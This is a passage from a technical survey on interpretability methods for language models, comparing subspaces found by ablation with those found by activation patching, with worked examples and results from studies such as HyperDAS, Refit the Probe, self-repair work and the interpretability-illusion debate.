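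Todd and colleagues also applied each of their two subspaces to the other's task. Neither could produce the other task's counterfactual answers, although both subspaces have 16 dimensions and are at the same attention layer. This test used two variables under one intervention, and it is a useful example of clear failure. An ablation-found subspace that captures the same variable as a patching-found one should do much better.

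### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A subspace can transfer a behaviour just because it contains almost all of the representation. The *RAVEL* benchmark penalises this with two scores, which *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls Cause and Iso. Cause is the share of patches that change the targeted attribute to the source's value, and Iso is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. The overall Disentangle score is their average.

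The average of Cause and Iso can be misleading. A patch that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 100, so it scores 50. A patch that transfers every attribute also scores 50, because its Cause is 100 and its Iso is 0. Sun and colleagues tested several versions of their method on Llama3-8B, and the table gives the results averaged over five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. "Separate" means they trained one model for each kind of entity, and "joint" means they trained one model for all five.

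| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS (DAS trained on both goals) | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, separate, free choice of positions | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, separate, symmetric positions | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS, joint, symmetric positions | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

The last version has the highest Iso, but only because its patches rarely change anything. Two subspaces with equal Disentangle scores could therefore fail in opposite ways, so a comparison should report both parts of the score.

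The cross-application table can report both Cause and Iso in each cell. For patching, Cause would be the share of sentences whose verb changes from singular to plural, and Iso the share whose tense stays the same. For ablation, Cause would measure the loss of correct number, and Iso the preservation of correct tense. If patching A changes number as often as patching B but also changes tense, A contains the number variable along with something else, which a single score per cell would not show.

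HyperDAS also shows how a flexible search can score high on both Cause and Iso without finding the variable. It uses a second neural network that takes the model's states for both prompts as input and selects the token positions and subspace to patch. That network could learn to patch a useful position when the base prompt is about the targeted attribute and an irrelevant position otherwise. Both scores would then be high, even though the subspace itself would not separate the attributes. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the base prompt's attribute from the second network.

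Most of the free-position version's improvement over MDAS came from reading the attribute at one position and writing it at another. For city names with three tokens, this version usually read from the last token of the source's name and wrote to the second-to-last token of the base's name. The symmetric version, which has to treat both prompts alike, scored only 0.9 points above MDAS.

Such a subspace has no direct counterpart under ablation, which has no source prompt and acts at a single position. If the model normally keeps a city's country at the last token, ablating the subspace at the second-to-last token may have no effect, even though patching there worked. In the cross-application table, this would appear as a failure of B under ablation and suggest a redundant copy. Requiring the patching search to read and write at the same position rules out a position mismatch as the cause,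 but lowers the patching score.

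## Removing one subspace and testing the other

Cross-application intervenes on one subspace while leaving the other in place. Even if the ablation-found subspace A and the patching-found subspace B both pass this test, they may be separate copies of subject number, each able to control the verb. A researcher can check by removing A, then patching B and testing whether a probe can still decode subject number from the state. If B affects the verb only through what it shares with A, the patch should now have no effect.

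### Keeping A removed while patching B

When A and B are at the same site, the order of the two steps matters. Suppose they are the same subspace. If the researcher ablates first and patches second, the patch overwrites the ablated component with the source's value and the verb changes, as though B were a second copy. The ablation therefore has to come last:

h′ = (I − Π_A)(h_b + Π_B(h_s − h_b)) + Π_A c

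Here Π_A = P_A P_Aᵀ and Π_B = P_B P_Bᵀ are the projections onto the two subspaces, I is the identity matrix, and c is the ablation constant. The right comparison is the base run with A ablated and nothing patched.

Even this version can mislead. In the two-coordinate example from the theory, the base state is (−0.5, −2), the source state is (0.5, −2), and z = h₁ + h₂ + 2. Only the first coordinate carries subject number. Let A be (1, 0), the direction an ideal erasure method would return, and let B be the patching direction at 22.5°. Mean ablation of A gives (0, −2), where z = 0 and "is" and "are" are tied. Patching along B adds (0.854, 0.354) to the base state, and ablating A then sets the first coordinate to 0. This leaves z = 0.354, which puts "are" ahead of "is", so B seems to work without A. But the second coordinate is the same in both sentences, and it changed only because the patch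 took subject number from the first coordinate and wrote part of it into the second.

The residual version of the test closes this leak by projecting A out of B before patching:

R = P_B − P_A(P_AᵀP_B)

The columns of R span the part of B orthogonal to A, and the researcher patches an orthonormal basis of that span. In the example, the residual is the direction (0, 1). Both sentences have the value −2 along it, so patching it changes nothing, which is the correct result for a network with one copy.

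The singular values of R are the sines of the principal angles between A and B. A direction that A and B share exactly has a sine of zero and drops out. In practice the two fits will differ slightly, leaving a short remainder that the orthonormal basis scales up to unit length. Suppose the network writes and uses subject number along one direction u, and A and B each miss u by 10° in unrelated directions. The residual of B then has a cosine of 0.12 with u, and patching it has 1.5% of the effect of patching B, so small errors in the fits have little effect on the patching test.

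Reading the variable with a new probe is much more sensitive to slight misalignment. Removing A in this case leaves sin 10°, or 17%, of the difference between singular and plural states. If these states differ by 2 along u and vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the remaining difference is 0.35, and a new probe would still classify about 96% of the subjects correctly. So a variable that stays readable may indicate slight misalignment rather than a second copy. Running the same test on two refits of B gives the noise floor, since removing either refit should leave nothing useful in the other.

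*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests two directions for context grounding, a model's reliance on the text in its prompt, by adding one direction to the state while continuously projecting out the other. The directions had a cosine of 0.146 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two tested. The added direction kept its effect in three of four cases. For example, it lowered the measured rate from 0.782 to 0.556 in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the fourth case, the rate rose only from 0.504 to 0.547 (p = 0.07), possibly because the projection had already raised it from 0.467 and left little room for improvement. The two directions therefore seem to work largely independently, although the experiment added a vector instead of patching.

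### What the outcomes suggest

Four simple structures predict different results. "Patching B" in the table means patching its residual if both subspaces are at the same site.

| Structure | Behaviour after removing A | Number readable in B after removing A | Patching B with A removed | Patching A with B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier, shared by A and B | Fails | No | No effect | No effect |
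| Two copies, both in use | Weaker or intact | Yes | Works | Works |
| Two copies, only A's in use | Fails | Yes | No effect | Works |
| A feeds B at a later layer | Fails | No | Works | No effect |

When a model uses two copies of a variable, removing one can make the other look more powerful. Let the copies be h₁ and h₂, each with value −1 in the base and +1 in the source, and let z = h₁ + h₂. Patching h₂ alone raises z from −2 to 0, a tie. After mean ablation sets h₁ to 0, the same patch raises z from −1 to 1 and the verb changes. The patch raises z by 2 both times, but a study that counted changed verbs would report that patching B works only when A has been removed.

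A patching search does not favor a subspace that contains only an unused copy of the variable. An unused copy can still be in the residual of B if the researcher chose more dimensions than necessary. The table therefore has separate columns for reading the variable and patching it.

The last row describes a chain in which A is a subspace in layer 5, B is a subspace in layer 12, and the layers between compute B's value from A's. Ablating A also removes the value in B, but patching B restores one. In the reverse test, patching A changes B's value, but ablating B then removes it. This asymmetry shows which subspace feeds the other.

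Researchers can also measure how much of A's effect passes through B. After ablating A, they restore B's value from the intact run of the same sentence. If this repairs 80% of the damage, B carries about 80% of what the behaviour needed from A. Quirke calls such a repair "ablation reversal" and notes that it shows only that the damage is reversible in the same prompt. To show that B transfers subject number, researchers still need to patch B from another sentence.

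Chains also run between token positions. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on subject-verb agreement, with up to three distractor phrases like "near the senators". The models reached at least 99.2% accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs, so the fourth must have had another route. Patching recovered the right answer completely after that attention step and not at all after the embedding. In these models, subspaces at the subject and the verb could carry the same variable at different stages.

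### Refitting the probe

Most ablation studies report the second column of the table, whether the behaviour fails. This result can test whether the variable is necessary for the behaviour only if the ablation removed the variable. Yuhang Jiang tests that assumption in *Refit the Probe*.

Jiang trained small models on three tasks and tested whether their states encoded the correct answer at each position:

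- **Parity:** whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd or even (2 classes).
- **Permutations:** the combined result of all the reorderings of three objects so far (6 classes).
- **Brackets:** how many brackets are still open in a sequence with two bracket types (11 classes, from 0 to 10).

Jiang trained four copies of each of five architectures, starting from different seeds. The architectures were a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state through mostly linear steps. Each model had four layers and a 128-entry state.

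For every model, Jiang trained a linear probe, ablated its direction, and trained a new probe on the ablated states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in the transformer's first layer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Mamba's last layer on parity. It also recovered after Jiang ablated all K − 1 directions that a probe for K classes uses.

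The models' performance did not reveal this. On brackets, ablating a single direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could read the depth as well as before. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%. Because the variable was still present after ablation, these drops don't show whether the models needed it.

Jiang explains the result with a two-coordinate state h = (y, y), in which the network stores the same binary variable twice. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, y). A probe that reads the first coordinate then fails, but a new probe can read y from the second. The ablation breaks the behaviour if later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't affect it if they use the second.

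In the same example, a search for the most damaging direction can find one whose ablation doesn't erase the variable. Suppose y is −1 or +1 and later layers use only the first coordinate. The output gradient is then (1, 0) and the state varies along (1, 1), so by the bisector rule from the theory, the most damaging direction is at 22.5° to the first coordinate axis. Zero ablation along it turns (y, y) into (−0.21y, 0.5y). Later layers now receive the opposite sign, but a probe can still read y perfectly. If later layers used the sum of both coordinates, the search would return (1, 1)/√2, and ablating that direction would erase both copies.

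An ablation-found subspace may contain all, some or none of the variable's spare copies, depending on which ones later layers use. If a patching-found subspace still carries the variable after the ablation, it may hold a copy whose removal would not have improved the ablation search's objective. Researchers should use a probe to check for such a copy before concluding that the two subspaces carry different variables.

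### Erasing the variable completely

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), with a fixed limit on the number of directions, to make the variable unreadable, and ablated all the directions it collected. This was destructive in nine of ten cases for parity and permutations. The fairest comparison for brackets, where the search always reached its limit of 100 directions, is at 32 directions. Ablating 32 directions cost the transformer 0.83 of its accuracy above chance and the two Mamba variants 0.56 and 0.67, compared with less than 0.04 for random subspaces of the same dimension.

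Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Their states have 768 entries, and the limit was 256 directions. The loss in the table is the share of above-chance accuracy the model lost, averaged over four seeds.

| Task | Model | New probe's accuracy after removal | Loss from removing probe directions | Loss from removing random directions |
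|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

The parity results are clear evidence that the models used the information the probes could read. Removing that information caused losses of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for removing random subspaces. However, the losses varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The removal was also incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs fell to chance (0.5 for parity and 0.09 for brackets). The comparison is weaker on brackets because removing random subspaces also did a lot of damage in Pythia.

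The number of directions removed does not measure how many copies of the variable the states contain. For a binary variable, projecting out the difference between the two class averages makes the averages equal, so a logistic probe trained on the same states after projection learns only a constant prediction. Removing this one direction is enough, however many coordinates carry the variable. INLP needs more directions because each probe's direction differs from the difference between the averages, which leaves part of that difference for the next probe. The earlier result on gender in word vectors shows the same contrast.

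In the residual test, an INLP subspace with 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions will contain about 78% of the squared length of a random direction, so projecting that subspace out of B leaves little to patch even if the two are unrelated. The researcher should use the smallest subspace whose removal reduces a newly trained probe to chance accuracy.

Jiang also found that the layer where a probe was most accurate was not always the layer where ablating its direction did the most harm. For brackets in the pretrained Mamba, the probe was best in layer 23, where ablation reduced accuracy by 0.67%, but ablation did the most harm in layer 19, reducing accuracy by 46.3%. Two searches that each choose their best layer could therefore return subspaces several layers apart, and the researcher would have to test for a chain.

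The software can also cause a mismatch. A Mamba block returns its output and the running state separately, and the running state lacks that output until the next block adds it. Someone who reads one vector and intervenes on the other is comparing different quantities. Jiang measured a relative difference of 0.31 in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 at either end.

A probe direction can also capture almost none of the variation in the state. The pretrained Mamba's parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, because converting the probe's weights from standardised features back to the original state gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. Ablating this direction therefore removed very little from the state, and accuracy fell by only 0.02%. Replacing the state one layer earlier with the state from another input, however, recovered 97.5% of the difference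 in the output score.

All these tests apply only to linearly readable information. Suppose one coordinate is a random sign s and another is s times y. Neither coordinate's average depends on y, so a logistic probe learns nothing, but multiplying the two gives y exactly. INLP would stop immediately and leave the variable intact. Jiang found that a small nonlinear probe was at most 0.75 points more accurate than a linear one in the layers of main interest, so nonlinear encoding is unlikely to be a major factor before ablation, but this does not rule out a nonlinear remainder afterwards. Earlier work that Jiang cites made information unreadable to one kind of nonlinear probe and found that another kind could still read it.

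Removing a variable completely can also be harmless because the model does not need it. Sharma and colleagues trained transformers to continue bracket sequences by closing the most recent open bracket. The number of open brackets could be read from the state, but ablating its subspace had almost no effect. This does not contradict Jiang's result, because his models had to output that number, while Sharma's had to output the type of the next closing bracket. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy over long distances by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

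### Orthogonal subspaces can interact in later layers

Projecting A out of B makes the two subspaces orthogonal at one site, so ablating one leaves the other's value unchanged there, but can still change it in later layers. Suppose the state is (3, 1), where the first coordinate is A's value and the second is B's, and the next layer adds A's value to B's. The state becomes (3, 4). If we ablate A before that layer, the state is (0, 1) both before and after it, so B's value after the layer is 1 instead of 4.

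In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues tested whether ablating one refusal direction affects another. They computed the first direction as a difference of means and trained the second to be orthogonal to it. They then ablated each in turn and measured the cosine between the other and the model's state, at the last token of 128 prompts and in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction made the other less present in later layers.

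They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, in every layer l considered,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. The ablation here applies in every layer, so that later layers cannot write the direction back. When Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating these equations to the training objective, they found a direction that satisfied them almost exactly with respect to the difference of means.

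The cosine is a slightly awkward measure here because it also depends on the length of the state. If x = (3, 4), its cosine with the first axis is 0.6. Ablating the second axis gives (3, 0) and raises the cosine to 1, even though the first coordinate is still 3. A single direction usually accounts for a small part of the length of a state with thousands of entries, so the error is often minor. For larger subspaces, it would be safer to compare the coordinates themselves, for example by measuring how much of the difference between singular and plural in B remains after removing A.

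Representationally independent subspaces can still carry the same variable. If an early layer writes subject number into both A and B, and no later layer copies it from one to the other, ablating either subspace leaves the other unchanged, even though both encode subject number. Representational independence does rule out one subspace affecting the other.

Ablating the same two directions at several depths is another way to look for shared processing. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two directions 75° apart in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for requests for harmful content and one for questions about the model itself. To find out whether two circuits produced the model's refusals or two detectors fed one later mechanism, they ablated features associated with each direction in layers 9, 20 and 31. Ablating the harmful-content features had almost no effect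 in layer 9 but a clear effect on their own category in layer 20. Ablating the self-reference features already had a moderate effect in layer 9.

Khindkar and Povarova conclude that two circuits are more likely, but the evidence is weak. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and the confidence interval for the self-reference features in layer 20 included zero. In layer 31, ablating the harmful-content features affected both categories, as one would expect if the two paths had merged by then. Effects that start in different layers and overlap in a late layer would fit two detectors and one mechanism well.

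### Self-repair

Ablating part of a language model often changes what the rest of the network does, although we have assumed so far that it doesn't. *The Hydra Effect* reported that when one attention layer is removed, another layer can compensate, which is called self-repair. This happens even in models trained without dropout (random deletion of parts of the network during training, which would encourage backups). Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text. The model compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but rarely in full. It did so even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. The final normalisation step, which rescales the state, can produce part of the effect.

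Self-repair complicates the test because B may carry subject number only when A is removed. The patch would then work after the ablation, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the intact network has two working copies.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied such backups in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task described earlier. Three attention heads, the name movers, normally write the right name to the output. Removing all three reduced the score difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads compensated for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the score difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

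Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. They therefore score each component u by how much its ablation effect grows once a set S is gone:

score(u) = effect of ablating u with S removed − effect of ablating u with S in place

This score distinguished the eight known backups from other heads at 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the name movers in particular. The evidence is weaker beyond this task, where the score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only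 0.12.

The same comparison works for subspaces. Let D(A), D(B) and D(A, B) be the damage from ablating A, B and both. If D(A, B) is greater than D(A) + D(B), one subspace was compensating for the loss of the other. If all three are equal, the two subspaces depend on a single carrier or form a chain, and only the patching tests can distinguish these cases. A patching search in the intact network could easily miss a dormant backup at the same site. An ablation search over several directions is more likely to include it, because removing the backup as well increases the damage. A could then have more dimensions than B, although both contain the carrier that the network normally uses.

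Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups wake up at all. In their true/false task, they describe the contribution of a later component r to the correct answer as

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is the dose from the theory, applied here to the main signal (1 in the intact model, 0 at the neutral point). A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition shrinks and the component appears to help. Of the 68 components that responded reliably, 52 were counterweights. As the signal weakened and then reversed, the contribution of one Gemma neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9.

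On this account, self-repair is a fixed property of the intact network that ablation reveals. The two accounts overlap, because a component with own_r = −γ_r contributes nothing in the intact model and −γ_r at the neutral point, so it looks dormant and still follows a straight line. The known backups in GPT-2 small also weren't fully dormant, since they already contributed 0.57. Ahmad and colleagues tested only ten of the heads in that circuit. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

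A more direct control is to hold the suspected backup at its intact value. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the eight backups to their outputs from the intact run, which lowered the score by a further 0.57. Fixing the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, against 0.27 for random heads, with a large spread. If B lies in a later layer than A, the researcher can likewise ablate A and fix B at its intact value. If the behaviour survives the ablation both with and without B fixed, B's ordinary value was enough, and B is a working copy. If the behaviour fails only when B is fixed, the network depended on a change in B that the ablation caused.

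## Comparing a patched subspace with the whole state

The tests so far compare the ablation-found subspace A and the patching-found subspace B with each other. Both subspaces could pass these tests and still change the verb by a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary sentences. Whole-state patching can help detect this because it involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computes at that site. If patching one subspace has a large effect where patching the whole state has almost none, we have reason to doubt that the subspace carries the variable as the network uses it.

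### How a patch can use a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a subspace can arise. A patch changes the output only if the inputs differ along the patched subspace and later layers respond to that difference, but the difference and the response can come from two separate directions. Let u be a disconnected direction, along which the base and source inputs differ but which has no effect on later layers. Let q be a dormant direction, which affects later layers but along which the two inputs have the same value. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output.

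Now we patch along v = (u + q)/√2, with u and q orthogonal. The base and source differ along v by uᵀΔ/√2, and the patch adds this amount times v to the base state. The state therefore moves by uᵀΔ/2 along q, which the network uses, even though the network doesn't use the difference along u.

Their example is a linear network that copies a number x from input to output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

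| Patched direction | Patched state | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third coordinate, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |

The first two directions are orthogonal, and both transfer the source's number perfectly. But the second, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory, leaves the base's number in the coordinate that normally carries it. The three directions make up the whole state, so their effects add to +4. The illusory direction has an effect only because the patch separates it from the third direction, which normally cancels its effect.

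### The indirect-object case

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix (the down-projection) maps them to 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations along any direction in it has no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name-completion task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and that name mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributed almost nothing to the task.

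They trained two DAS directions for the position of the names, one in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the score difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the wrong name scored higher. A 100% reduction means the two names tied on average.

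| Patched part | Reduction in score difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP removed almost half of the score difference, although replacing the entire activation slightly helped the right answer. Removing the direction's null-space component, which cannot affect the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. That component also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction did. The test prompts used new names and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result.

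Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. So a DAS direction that works at this site isn't evidence that the layer has learned anything about the order of the names. The researchers expect the same problem in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

Makelov and colleagues use the direction in the residual stream as their example of DAS finding a faithful direction. No part of the residual stream is irrelevant to all later components, so as a stand-in for the relevant part they used the 192 dimensions that three name movers read. Restricting the direction to these dimensions barely changed its effect. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, which they computed without DAS. The heads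 known to produce the signal write to the DAS direction as well. They recommend the residual stream for such searches because everything computed earlier at that position must pass through it, whereas the real signal can bypass a patched site in an MLP.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, dispute both the test and the name. They apply the test to the copying network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

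This result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the remainder spans, which amounts to scaling the remainder to length one. Wu and colleagues expect this scaling to make the loss larger, but with it the patch gives 5 and the loss disappears. The illusory direction also passes with this scaling, because the network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both remainders are multiples of it. Without the scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. The copying network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions.

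Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, and they point out that a percentage reduction can look impressive when almost nothing happens. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score difference falls by half. Here, however, the average score difference was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% brings the odds down to about 6 to 1. The patch therefore substantially reduced the model's confidence, even though it rarely changed the answer.

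Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that changed the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues argue, such a direction may only return the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

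Researchers largely agree on what happens in the name-completion task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching in the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases, and patching in the MLP's hidden activations changed it in 4%. The disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. If we use the three directions in the table as coordinates, the copying network computes x + x − x, and the "illusory" direction is a second copy of the input that another coordinate cancels. Wu and colleagues see no reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and would treat a well-supported case as "latent causal structure".

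Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network allows both descriptions. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice because the illusory direction does not depend on the MLP's learned weights and would appear in nearly every layer between two communicating components. Making it look natural in a real model would also require mixing the MLP's coordinates with the residual stream's, although the two seem to have different functions.

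The comparison of A and B is about which variable the model uses on its own inputs. The whole-state result of −8% is directly relevant to this, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. If B is the MLP direction and A lies in the residual stream, a mismatch between them is little evidence of how the model represents the order of the names.

### Effects larger than the whole state's

Tanyel and Ayvaz used whole-state patching as a reference for learned effects in general. They measure effects in units of the total effect T, the change in the log odds when the source input replaces the entire base input. Patching the whole state at the readout, the last state before the output, has exactly this effect because everything that determines the answer passes through that state. Replacing the states at every position of one layer does too. Patching the whole state at a single position in an earlier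 layer has its own effect G, which has to be measured.

Researchers trained one-dimensional DAS at the readout on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With the standard loss, cross-entropy on the source's answer, patching the trained direction had an effect significantly larger than T in 1,103 of the 1,168 task-model combinations with enough data. T is how far the answer moves when the source run's complete state is patched in. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

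The bisector rule from the theory predicts how far such an effect can go. If all pairs share one output gradient, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, the largest effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state's, is

cos²(θ/2) / cos θ = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.207 for the 45° of the two-coordinate example. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect of a single direction to within 2.1–5.6%, again as a median per model. (These figures exclude Gemma-2, which limits the size of its output scores.)

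Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss to test whether the excess comes from the network or the objective. They started from the same initial directions but penalised the squared difference between the patch's effect and each pair's total effect. The resulting effect was typically within 3% of T. The excess therefore comes from an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, although the network has to contain a direction that allows them.

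In *CausalGym*'s subject-verb agreement pairs, the noun changes along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". If the change of noun pushed the verb the other way, whole-state patching would understate the effect of number. Pairs in which only the number changed rule out this explanation. Their median DAS effect was 1.20–2.14 T, almost the same as the 1.17–2.09 T on the original pairs, and it was above T in all 84 cases.

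The excess can persist on new sentences. In the name-completion task with two names, DAS stayed above T on new templates in all 13 cases. In 317 of the 1,103 cases with an excess, both patches gave the source's answer on every pair, so accuracy showed no difference between them.

### Effects where the whole state has none

Tanyel and Ayvaz then mapped 78 tasks through the layers of six small models by patching one part of the sentence at a time. Patching the DAS subspace had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input reached.

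A variable may be spread over two words, so that replacing one word's state has little effect unless the other changes too. They therefore also measured how much patching each site adds when another part of the sentence is patched too, and used the larger of the two effects as a stricter reference. Even by this measure, there were 4,300 sites where DAS had a significant effect and the whole state had none. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten was above 0.43 T. A researcher who searched for B at such a site could report a working subspace even though the network passes on almost nothing there.

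Much of the excess depends on changes in later attention patterns. Whole-state patching changes how much a later head attends to a position only through differences that the head reads. Patching a learned direction can turn a difference that the head does not read into one that it does, by the same mechanism as the dormant direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

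The excess can occur without training. Outside the name-completion task, three untrained directions were compared with the whole state. The difference of means had 0.88 times the whole state's summed effect, the average output gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. DAS trained to match the whole state's effect at each site followed that effect closely, with a slope of 0.91 and no offset. Training it to produce the total effect T at every site still left an excess, because most sites carry only part of T.

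### Published scores and a three-step check

In their later paper on sentiment, Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a single DAS direction in Pythia-1.4b produced 109.8% of the change in the output score that a change of sentiment should produce. Their code patched the direction at every position of a layer, where replacing the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code with three initialisations and got 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published score is compatible with 100%. Only one of seven models, Pythia-410m, gave a clear sign of exceeding 100%, with a score of 198.8%, and even there the widest version of the range included 100%. In any case, a score above 100% is not evidence that the direction isolates sentiment better than the whole state does.

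In *CausalGym*, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the error, linear probes and differences of means scored close to whole-state patching, and DAS still scored above it. The published advantage of DAS over probes is therefore probably too large.

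They recommend three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, including its effect together with one other part of the sentence, and give a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose.
3. If the whole state has no clear effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

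They also recommend repeating each measurement with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of the check on the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects in multiples of T.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
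| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

In the whole-state column, "sweet" matters five times as much as "cherished", although DAS alone makes "cherished" in layer 10 look like the most important site inside the network. Fixing attention makes no difference at the readout because no attention layer follows it.

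A ratio near one does not prove that a direction is correct, because the illusory direction in the copying network has exactly the effect of the whole state and would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so a ratio moderately above one doesn't mean a direction is useless. The check measures the size of the effect, while the null-space test examines how the direction produces it.

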